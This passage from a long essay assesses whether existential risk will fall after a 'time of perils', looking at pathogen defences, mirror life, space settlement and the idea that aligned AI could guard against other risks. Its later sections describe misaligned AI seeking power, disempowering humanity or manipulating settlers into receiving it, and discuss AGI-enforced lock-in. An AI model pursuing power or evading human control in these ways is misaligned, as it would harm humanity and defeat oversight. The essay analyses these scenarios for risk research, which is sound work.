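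6. AI that shares human aims will block AI that doesn't, along with many other threats.
7. Advanced technology will make policies stable. For example, AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50%, and the risk there at about one in a million per century, leaving aside unusual possibilities such as our world being a simulation that somebody might switch off. That risk is a hundred times lower than the 0.01% in the standard example. If it followed two perilous centuries with 20% risk each, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 16,000v.

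Four of these items are defences in the strict sense, meaning that they keep people alive even when a disaster or an attack happens. The others are space and AI, which are arguments in their own right, and policing, which can enforce a ban on weapons but does not make the weapons harmless.

Protection from natural disasters matters only for reducing existential risk from about 0.01% a century, the upper bound on natural risk, to Shulman's figure of one in a million.

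Nuclear winter is the worldwide cold that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Harvests might fail even in countries that took no part. With cheap enough energy, those countries could grow food under lamps or make it in factories. The countries at war might still lose most of their people, but humanity would survive.

Local production would help survivors rebuild, but it would also give many more people access to powerful tools. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom recommends having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. The United States is still some way from this. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government's screening system covers federally funded science, and Congress would have to extend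 it to other customers.

### Defences against pathogens

An epidemic grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. Early detection gives people time to react, while barriers and clean air reduce the number of infections, and their effects multiply. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect ten people. If air disinfection prevents 80% of infections and respirators prevent 80% of the rest, the average drops to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. But if people use these measures only in places where 60% of infections happen, the average drops only to 4.2 and the epidemic keeps growing. Shulman's list therefore specifies defences that are cheap and used everywhere.

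Detection is hardest when a disease spreads silently. HIV circulated for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Health agencies now test sewage for known viruses. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also reveal a virus that nobody was looking for, though most of that material comes from harmless microbes. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems and discusses how to build systems that are always ready.

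Barriers are the most mature of the three. A well-fitted disposable respirator cuts the airborne particles the wearer inhales about tenfold, and a reusable one that covers the whole face can cut them about fiftyfold. The difficulty is having enough respirators, and hospitals ran short in early 2020.

Far-UVC lamps are a promising way to disinfect indoor air, but few buildings have them. They emit ultraviolet light that kills microbes but barely penetrates skin, so they can run while people are in the room. In a room-sized test chamber, the lamps reduced airborne bacteria by about 98%. They also produce some ozone.

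Physical defences have a great advantage over vaccines because they don't depend on knowing the pathogen. The number of possible viruses is practically unlimited, but the same air filter or ultraviolet lamp can stop many different airborne viruses, including ones not yet discovered.

None of this will happen by itself. Only a few years after a pandemic that killed millions, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urges President Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update national strategies.

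### Whether attack stays cheaper than defence

Defenders have to be ready for every pathogen that could work, because an attacker needs only one. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Giving eight billion people $100 worth of protection each would cost $800 billion, eight million times as much.

But defence can work even if it costs more than attack. Bostrom counts a vulnerability as closed when people can stop the damage at a reasonable cost, and $800 billion is less than 1% of annual world output. Defenders are also far richer and more numerous than the people who want to destroy everything.

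A more serious worry is that attackers will adapt. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for seven kinds of result in research on dangerous organisms. Several of these would help an attacker overcome defences, such as making an organism resist vaccines or drugs, helping it evade detection, and making it more stable or easier to spread. A filter is harder to evade than a vaccine, but a hardier microbe might survive longer under an ultraviolet lamp.

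Attackers can also regain the advantage after defenders have taken it. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, partly because they had missiles on submarines, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Bostrom quotes a former American fleet commander who said the United States could once track individual Soviet submarines. Better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten smaller nuclear arsenals in the same way.

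Rethink Priorities doubts that existing evidence can settle whether biotechnology will favour attack or defence. If it favours attack, somebody would have to stop people from using the weapons, and the surveillance needed to do that might be politically impossible.

### When nothing dangerous is left to discover

Another version of the argument assumes that the number of possible dangerous discoveries is finite. Humanity would then eventually make them all, and the risk of introducing new ones would end, even if defences were sometimes slow to catch up. Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

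Suppose four dangerous technologies arrive this century, each with a 5% chance of destroying humanity. Together they pose a risk of about 19%. If the number of new dangerous technologies halves every century, there will be about eight in all, and humanity has a 66% chance of surviving them. If four keep arriving every century, humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving ten centuries.

As in the "Russian roulette" model, the total risk depends on how many dangerous discoveries remain, not on how soon people make them. Nobody knows how many there are. Rethink Priorities points out that if technological progress has no limit, new threats may always be possible, and that even limited progress could bring dangers nobody has thought of. The laws of physics presumably limit progress, but people may not reach those limits for thousands of years.

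Reaching technological maturity would also end only transition risk. A mature civilisation would know how to make every weapon that can exist, and Bostrom allows that destruction might still be easier than defence. The world would then be permanently dangerous, because there would be no better defence left to invent.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

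Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Bostrom imagines a world where they could be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few people in every large population would have used the weapons.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

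Weapons that are easy to make are only one way this could happen. A technology might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or give millions of people an incentive to act in ways whose small harms add up to a disaster. It might also have a hidden danger that even careful and cooperative users would overlook.

Bostrom argues only that nobody can reasonably be confident that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is false. Even if it is true, the Time of Perils Hypothesis may be true as well. A black ball need not cause extinction, because "devastation" starts at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. The world might also leave the semi-anarchic condition before drawing a black ball.

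But that way out relies mainly on policing and world government, with protective technology only helping. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each tried once a century to release something that would kill everyone, keeping the risk per century at 0.01% would mean missing no more than one attempt in 80 million. Changing people's motives would help little. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a few of them might be enough to cause the destruction.

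In Bostrom's sketch of near-perfect policing, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would scan for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check anything it flagged. This would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepts that black balls of this kind may exist but rejects worldwide state surveillance as the answer. Such a system carries the same danger of permanent tyranny as a world authority that nobody can overthrow.

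### Mirror life

Mirror life may be a black ball that people have noticed before drawing it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had spent years working towards creating mirror bacteria, warned against doing so in the journal *Science*. Members of the group explain in Think Global Health that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to clear a mirror infection. The viruses and amoebae that keep natural bacteria in check would probably have trouble with mirror bacteria too. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread through the environment like an invasive species and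 keep infecting people, other animals and possibly plants.

Shulman's defences would provide only partial protection. Filters, heat and ultraviolet light work on either form, so people could keep the air in their buildings safe. But stopping transmission between people would not end the outbreak, because the bacteria would live outdoors, and ultraviolet lamps could not cover all fields and forests. People might have to grow food indoors to survive, as in a nuclear winter, but with no prospect of conditions outdoors recovering.

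The case also shows how long a danger can go without much attention. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that scientists first warned against such organisms in 1992. The European Union, the United States and China nevertheless funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The researchers were curious and wanted to make useful medicines, so this was the kind of danger Bostrom describes as hidden from well-meaning people. They had time to reconsider because the work was difficult. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away.

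Restraint came quickly after the 2024 warning. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In July 2026, Ireland found no group known to be working on it, and the U.S. Government included creating mirror organisms in the research it will not fund.

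The American policy does not ban all such research. It says that stopping all of it would require further legislation, and in most cases it allows purely computational work, including the design of new organisms. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published in September by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

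This should be easier than most prohibitions, because no industry depends on mirror bacteria, and work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, can continue. But it will become harder to enforce. Ireland quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which said in March 2026 that laboratories had already made enzymes that can copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could increase "the range of actors" able to try building a whole organism. Built-in safeguards would not help for long. The scientists writing in Think Global Health consider making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but think someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove that restriction.

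### How long defences and prohibitions last

A defence protects people whether or not everyone obeys the law. A ceiling lamp that kills microbes works under any government, as long as someone replaces it when it wears out. Defences mostly fail because people neglect them or attackers find a way around them. Vaccination had eliminated smallpox by 1980. Countries then stopped vaccinating, so most people born since would have no immunity if somebody rebuilt the virus.

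A prohibition has to work everywhere, every year. If one violation could end humanity, keeping the risk at 0.01% a century means holding the chance of a violation to about one in a million a year, even as the banned technology gets easier to make. Actual rules change far more often than once a century. *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the 2026 policy on this research replaced one from 2024, along with frameworks from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

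Prohibitions can also weaken defences. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the new policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy exempts essential medical products, but the research behind a vaccine often starts long before anyone is planning a product.

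Prohibition is more promising as a way to gain time. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. He notes that even a month's delay could matter. A ban on an engineered virus might have to last only until most buildings have clean air, but a ban on mirror life would have to last as long as humanity does, unless someone finds a way to protect the outdoors.

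Defences against pathogens could arrive soon enough for the Time of Perils Hypothesis, since their main components, such as filters and lamps, already exist and would take decades to install. But these defences could not reduce total risk nearly enough. Ord's estimates imply that engineered pandemics account for about a fifth of existential risk, so perfect protection from them would lower a risk of 20% a century to about 16%. Most of the remaining risk comes from AI, which these defences would not reduce.

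Even if something else dealt with AI, unforeseen dangers would remain. Ord puts the chance that unforeseen man-made risks cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 3%, roughly the same as for engineered pandemics. If only that 3% a century remained after two perilous centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 0.55v. General-purpose defences would stop some of the new dangers, and once technology matured, new ones might eventually stop appearing. Until then, if each century brought one new technology capable of killing everyone, defenders would have to succeed 9,999 times in 10,000 to keep the risk at 0.01% a century.

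## Fourth argument: settling other worlds

A single failed defence could end humanity only because everyone lives on the same planet. If people also lived elsewhere, a plague or a war could kill everyone on Earth and humanity would still survive. Immediately after introducing the time of perils, Sagan concluded that every surviving civilisation has to become spacefaring for "the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive", as *High risk, low reward* quotes him. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought humanity might face extinction if it failed to settle space within a hundred years.

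The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends space settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that Earth's biosphere is a single system, and so more fragile than several would be. He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a one-in-100-million chance of wiping out humanity each year. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about 100 million years on Earth, which will stay habitable for about a billion. Anyone who wants humanity to last longer should want it to leave eventually. But the same estimate implies a risk of only one in a million per century, so it gives no reason to hurry.

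### How independence reduces risk

Suppose humanity has k settlements, counting Earth, and each fails with probability p in a given century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same century is p^k. With p at 20%, that is 4% for two settlements, 0.8% for three and 0.0064% for six. Six settlements would therefore bring the risk below 0.01% a century, even if each remained as dangerous as pessimists think Earth is.

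Settling other worlds protects humanity in the long run only if the survivors keep resettling the worlds that fail. Otherwise the number of settlements can only shrink. If each settlement independently had a 20% chance of failing each century, then without resettlement ten settlements would all be gone after about fourteen centuries on average, and a million after about 65.

The calculation also assumes that nothing can destroy every settlement at once. If a shared cause does so with probability q per century, the total risk is

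q + (1 − q)p^k.

More settlements shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the risk can never fall below q. The table assumes a risk of 20% for a single world and varies how much of it comes from shared causes.

| Part of the risk that is shared | One world | Two worlds | Five worlds | Ten worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.1% | 0.23% | 0.2% |
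| 10% | 20% | 5.3% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 11.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 16.2% | 16% | 16% |

If shared causes account for even a tenth of the risk, having more than five worlds makes almost no difference. For the total to fall from 20% to 0.01%, shared causes could account for no more than 1/2,000 of the original risk.

### Which dangers can travel

Thorstad objects that settlement would protect people mainly from the smallest risks. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are extremely unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, so settlement would remove nearly all natural risk. But Ord puts natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Climate change, which settlers on another planet would also escape, adds about 1 in 1,000. Eliminating both would lower Ord's total from 16.7% to about 16.6%.

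Settlement may do little against engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, which make up about 80% of that total. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine could take control of all life on Earth and then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars. He finds it equally hard to believe that people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen would fail to get it to another planet. Ord thinks that disease, war and tyranny on one planet would make them somewhat more likely on others, and that misaligned AI would probably reach every settled planet.

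If AI and pathogens always reached every settlement, the last row of the table would apply and risk would stay at about 16%. That is probably too pessimistic about pathogens. A journey to Mars takes months, long enough for symptoms of most infections to appear before the ship arrives, though an attacker could still carry a pathogen there in a sealed container. If no pathogen ever crossed space but misaligned AI always did, risk would still be about 12% a century. If risk fell to that level after two perilous centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 0.15v, only slightly more than the 0.1v it is worth if risk never falls.

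### Settlements that cut themselves off

In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Rendall says he thinks Thorstad dismisses settlement too quickly. Rendall grants that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but doubts that all would. With enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived.

An AI that spreads by radio needs somebody to receive it. Rendall expects some groups to leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and to refuse all contact with other worlds. Their isolation might not be perfect, since even totalitarian governments couldn't stop everyone from listening to foreign broadcasts, and a superintelligent AI might be very good at tricking people into listening. But some settlements might stay isolated, perhaps with help from their own AI systems.

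One commenter on the post replied that a hostile AI wouldn't need a receiver, because it could send a machine to kill the settlers. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would be far more fragile than Earth. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers so far away, and that defenders might see it coming. The commenter responded that an AI might also have no reason to kill the inhabitants of a remote island on Earth. An AI that wanted to turn all available matter into computers would have a reason to destroy both the island and the colony.

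Rendall's reply has a weakness, at least within the solar system. An AI content to leave distant hermits alone might also leave some people alive on Earth, in which case settlement would not be what saved humanity, while an AI determined to kill everyone would probably go after the hermits too.

Isolation also makes it harder for a settlement to survive. Rendall suggests that some settlements might give up modern technology, or fall back to Neolithic conditions after a disaster, and still survive for a long time. That would require a planet where people can breathe the air and grow food outdoors, and nobody has found one. On Mars, losing modern technology would be fatal. Settlers who kept it could build dangerous AI or pathogens of their own, and if they avoided all contact, nobody would resettle their world after they died.

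A colony could still provide some protection without being fully independent. Another commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* argued that it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. This would help against disasters that end on their own. But shelters and food stores on Earth might provide much of the same protection, as Ćirković accepts, although he thinks many such measures would be more efficient in space.

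### How soon settlers could be far enough away

A 2018 article in the science magazine Nautilus named SpaceX, NASA and Mars One among the organisations hoping to colonise Mars. Mars One went bankrupt the following year, and by 2026 nobody had set foot on the planet. The only people living in space are the crews of stations in low orbit, who depend on supplies from Earth. Ćirković himself mentions that humanity has failed to settle Antarctica in any serious way, even though Antarctica, unlike Mars, has breathable air.

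A self-sufficient colony on Mars may still be possible within two or three centuries, soon enough to pass the test of timing. But Ćirković thinks it is the distances between stars that would protect people, and Mars is only minutes away by radio and months away by ship. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take a hundred years to cross ten light-years, while a radio warning sent when it departs would take ten, giving the people at the other end ninety years to prepare. A hostile signal, however, could arrive as early as the warning.

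Thorstad accepts that settlers in many star systems might be safe in this way, but he expects humanity to take many millennia to get there. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving the next two millennia.

MacAskill thinks settlement could begin much sooner if advanced AI leads to explosive technological progress. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. The craft would carry an AI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base on arrival. The estimate shows that energy need not prevent settlement, but it doesn't show that settlement is close, because humanity is nowhere near capturing the sun's total output.

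If MacAskill is right, Thorstad's objection about timing fails, but the argument from settlement then depends on advanced AI. Humanity would first have to survive the arrival of that AI, and settlement would help only with the risks that remained afterwards.

### War between worlds

Some writers, including the philosopher Émile Torres, think that expansion would make extinction more likely. Torres's Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) was inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*. Torres expects people on different worlds to diverge, partly through natural selection but mostly by using technology to alter their bodies and minds. Eventually they might be unable to understand or trust one another. Each world would arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and build more of their own.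 Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

On Earth, a government can keep its citizens from fighting, but Torres thinks space is too large for any government to do the same. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away. A police ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to get there, and a message confirming its arrival would take another 20 to come back. Torres also doubts that civilisations could deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, because there would be so many of them that victims might not know who had attacked. In a longer academic version of the argument, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concludes that for colonisation, "the longer the delay, the better".

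Deudney also warns of dangers within the solar system, which, once settled, he compares to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". One of his worries is that people might use asteroids as weapons, the danger that leads Ord to oppose deflection technology. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an EA Forum post, traces this worry to the early 1960s and credits Sagan with popularising it, partly in *Pale Blue Dot*, which also urges humanity to spread into space.

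Ćirković replies that Torres treats very different distances as the same. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which Ćirković compares to communication in ancient empires. Worlds would be as cut off from each other as Torres imagines only across much larger parts of the galaxy, where an invasion would be hardest to carry out. Unless the attackers had far better technology, defenders would have an enormous advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces. Defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal, while billions of other stars lay undefended. Rendall adds that countries need some contact to have anything to fight about, which is why Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war with each other.

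These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would cross interstellar space for plunder. They are less convincing for the attacker that worries Torres most, one that fears its neighbour and only wants to destroy it first. Whether fear leads to war may then depend on whether a surprise attack could succeed.

A laser attack would come without warning, because the first light to reach the target is the beam itself, but 80,000 Hours' *War in space* explains that a beam can't change course after it leaves. Somebody firing at the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy would see each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat that kept changing its orbit could be almost anywhere by then. One commenter on Rendall's post cited an estimate that, against targets that can react, lasers are effective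 only up to about one light-second, which is less than the distance from Earth to the Moon.

MacAskill also thinks it plausible that star systems will be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever first settled a system could hold it indefinitely. That would reduce the danger of conquest, but it would protect a tyranny as much as a free society, and it would make the first division of the stars very hard to undo.

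### Whether more worlds would stay safe

Settlement has one clear advantage over treaties and surveillance for making safety last. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* observed that a population spread over many worlds is harder to kill no matter who governs it, whereas people can overthrow a political institution. If no single disaster could reach every world, and survivors kept resettling the ones they lost, humanity could stay safe for a very long time.

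Some disasters might reach every world, however. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists dangers that could destroy a civilisation spanning a galaxy. Somebody might release self-replicating spacecraft that search for life and kill it. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space, would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. JordanStone guesses that the chance that physics allows vacuum decay is 50%, and that the list includes fewer than half of the dangers of this kind.

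A single settlement might be enough to start such a disaster, so the shared risk q would grow with the number of settlements. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying all the others, as well as a 20% chance of failing on its own. Adding settlements lowers the total risk until there are nine, when it is about 0.001% a century. Each further settlement adds more risk than it removes, and the total rises to 0.01% with a hundred settlements, 1% with ten thousand and 63% with a million.

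JordanStone concludes that preventing such disasters would require an extremely widespread and effective system of government, possibly in place before the first interstellar settlers leave. Safety would then depend on an authority much like the one in the argument from wisdom, but operating across light-years. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that spacecraft leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light might eventually be so far apart that no disaster could reach them all. Some of humanity's descendants would survive, even if most of what the others had built was lost.

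## Fifth argument: advanced AI will hold other risks down

A permanent ban on mirror bacteria, or a government able to police settlements light-years apart, would need somebody to stay vigilant for thousands of centuries. People are bad at this because they lose interest, they die, and their successors want other things. If humanity built AI far more capable than itself and gave it the right goals, that AI might guard against every other danger indefinitely.

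David Bernard, who analysed this idea for Rethink Priorities in 2023, says it is fairly common among people who worry about AI. By Ord's estimates, AI is also the largest source of existential risk, so the argument relies on the most dangerous technology to reduce the other risks.

Thorstad leaves this argument out of the case against the hypothesis, explaining in a footnote to a 2022 working paper that it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one article. On the EA Forum, Thorstad claimed only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. A commenter objected that the failure of a few particular arguments doesn't show that only AI could work. The commenter thought that people organised in new ways could probably form a system that corrected its own errors and withstood political upheaval, but that the methods are so far out of reach that one might as well call them AI.

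### From a capable AI to a safe world

Suppose a developer builds an AI system that is far more capable than people and aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended. If those goals include keeping humanity alive, the system could speed up work against known dangers, for example by designing vaccines and cheap defences. But somebody else might build a misaligned system a year later, and the first system would have to prevent that or defeat the new one.

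Supporters expect the first superhuman AI's head start to protect people from later ones. One commenter on Thorstad's post contrasted AI with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could happen in any year. If the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe people out, the commenter argued, a later one would find it hard to do so, because it would face an opponent of similar intelligence that had started earlier. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, also treats superintelligence as a one-time risk. It suggests that a benign superintelligence might permanently neutralise the other existential risks, which may be improbable but doesn't seem "wildly unlikely".

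On this view, AI is a transition risk, and surviving the transition would end the state risks too. But AI is a one-time risk only if the first aligned system controls what people build afterwards. Otherwise, each more capable generation of AI could go wrong in a new way.

Bostrom's singleton, a world order that acts as one agent, could provide that control. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill explains how a dominant country, company or coalition might set one up. The dominant group would write a constitution and train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand and enforce it. Every military and police robot would obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to this AGI. Engineers would keep copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the engineers would restart the original to check that those systems still had the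 same goals. MacAskill compares restarting the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means.

Rival countries could do something similar by treaty. Each would build its military and police AI to obey the agreement and would need to confirm that the other had done the same. That would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill considers possible in principle, given future advances. A country whose own army enforced the treaty could leave only if the treaty allowed it, whereas North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty by announcing its withdrawal.

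### Why such an institution might last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that an institution run by AGI, if it dominated the world militarily and economically, could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they think some versions would be terrible.

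Human regimes fall for reasons that might not apply to a worldwide institution that relied on aligned AI. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies on Earth. Its aligned machines would not join a coup, as human soldiers can. Leaders also die, but ending ageing might not prolong their rule by much. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

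The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution records only a little of what its authors thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma they never considered. A stored AGI could answer such questions. Computer files decay, but comparing several copies can correct the errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of changing before the next check, and the system then restores whichever value most copies hold. With three copies, it restores the wrong value about 0.03% of the time, and with eleven, less than once in two billion checks. More efficient codes exist, and engineers can protect long computations in a similar way.

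This works only if the errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also need copies in many places. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Preventing the goals from drifting is harder. A useful AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter what it values. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies of the unchanged original, briefing them in different ways and comparing their answers. The institution could also reset working systems often, and have less experienced copies supervise those that need long memories. If some argument reliably changed an AI's goals, the institution could prevent its systems from considering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

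Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. The three researchers put the cost of renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power at about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI to watch each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and a hundredfold drop would cut the annual cost to $7 trillion. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it prevented people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

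An institution wouldn't need all this from the start. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If each stage had a 5% chance of failure, the government would have a 36% chance of completing twenty stages, which would take more than ten million years. This calculation assumes that the twentieth stage, which lasts over five million years, is no more likely to fail than the first.

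Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about preserving information and resisting attack, and less confident about aligning the AI and keeping it aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but concede that they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. That is a remarkable conclusion about a technology whose basic design is still unknown, but the hypothesis requires only a small part of it to be true.

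### Eighteen premises

Bernard's report for Rethink Priorities breaks the case into 18 premises and asks how likely they all are to be true. They support a larger conclusion than the Time of Perils Hypothesis, namely that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because AI will bring a long and good future. They fall into four groups:

- Premises 1–6 say that risk is high now. AI that can plan and pursue goals will become feasible, people will have strong reasons to deploy it, and aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones. Some misaligned systems will seek power and could permanently disempower humanity. Other risks are substantial, but will not kill everyone before aligned AI arrives.
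- Premises 7–11 say that aligned AI will make the risk fall and keep it low.
- Premises 12–16 say that the resulting future will be large and good, for animals and digital minds as well as people, and that humanity will not meet aliens.
- Premises 17–18 are ethical. Value adds up across lives, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

The hypothesis itself depends most on premises 7–11, and they are not equally doubtful.

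Premise 7 is that aligned AI will be capable enough to solve the other existential risks. Bernard doubts that it could prevent supervolcanoes or gamma-ray bursts. That hardly matters for getting total risk down to 0.01% a century, because natural risk is probably no higher than that already. Bernard thinks great-power war could be even harder to deal with, and AI might make it more likely by speeding up arms races. To keep an AI aligned, developers may also have to limit its abilities, and it might then be too weak to solve the other risks.

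Under premise 8, aligned AI also eliminates the risk of misaligned AI. A dominant system could probably do this, but nobody knows how large its advantage would have to be, or how much freedom people would have to give up.

Error correction alone can't guarantee the ninth premise, that aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely. Bernard defines value drift as the AI's objectives coming to differ from those humanity has at the time, so an AI that never changed would still drift if humanity's objectives changed. For example, an AI guardian aligned with the morality of 1800 and copied perfectly ever since would still enforce that morality today.

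Premise 10 is that no bad actor ever controls an AI that does what its controllers intend. Solving alignment makes misuse a bigger problem in one respect, because an aligned AI would do what its controllers intend even if they were terrorists. The premise is stricter than it needs to be, because a criminal with a weak system might do little damage if the police had a much stronger one.

Premise 11 is that there are no unknown risks that the AI would fail to recognise and deal with in time. Nobody could ever be confident that this is literally true. But the hypothesis requires only that very few such risks be lethal, and a system that does more research than all human scientists together would be more likely to notice them in time.

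To show the effect of having so many premises, Bernard supposes that they are all necessary and independent. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance would then give the whole case a 0.00038% chance, or 0.56% if they gave each premise 75%.

Rethink Priorities offers these figures only as an illustration, and they are almost certainly too low for anyone who holds those credences. The premises are correlated, since an AI able to solve every other risk would probably also be able to stop a misaligned rival. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is manageable and AI is very capable, in which case each premise has a 90% chance of being true. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all 18 are true is 7.5%, about 20,000 times higher than if they were independent.

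Some of the premises are also unnecessary for a fall in risk. If aligned AI is no harder to build than misaligned AI, premise 3 is false, but a safe outcome is more likely. The premises about happy animals and additive ethics affect the value of the future, not whether anyone survives. With only premises 7–11, independent credences of 50% in each give a probability of 3%, and credences of 75% give 24%. The correlated example gives 30%. The answer therefore depends a lot on how one divides up the question. These figures also leave out the chance that humanity survives long enough to build the AI.

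### Faster discovery and rival guardians

An AI that designs vaccines can also help design pathogens. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence will confer, including how easily people could create dangerous technologies, and that this danger doesn't depend on an AI escaping control. Nielsen adds that much alignment work, though well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

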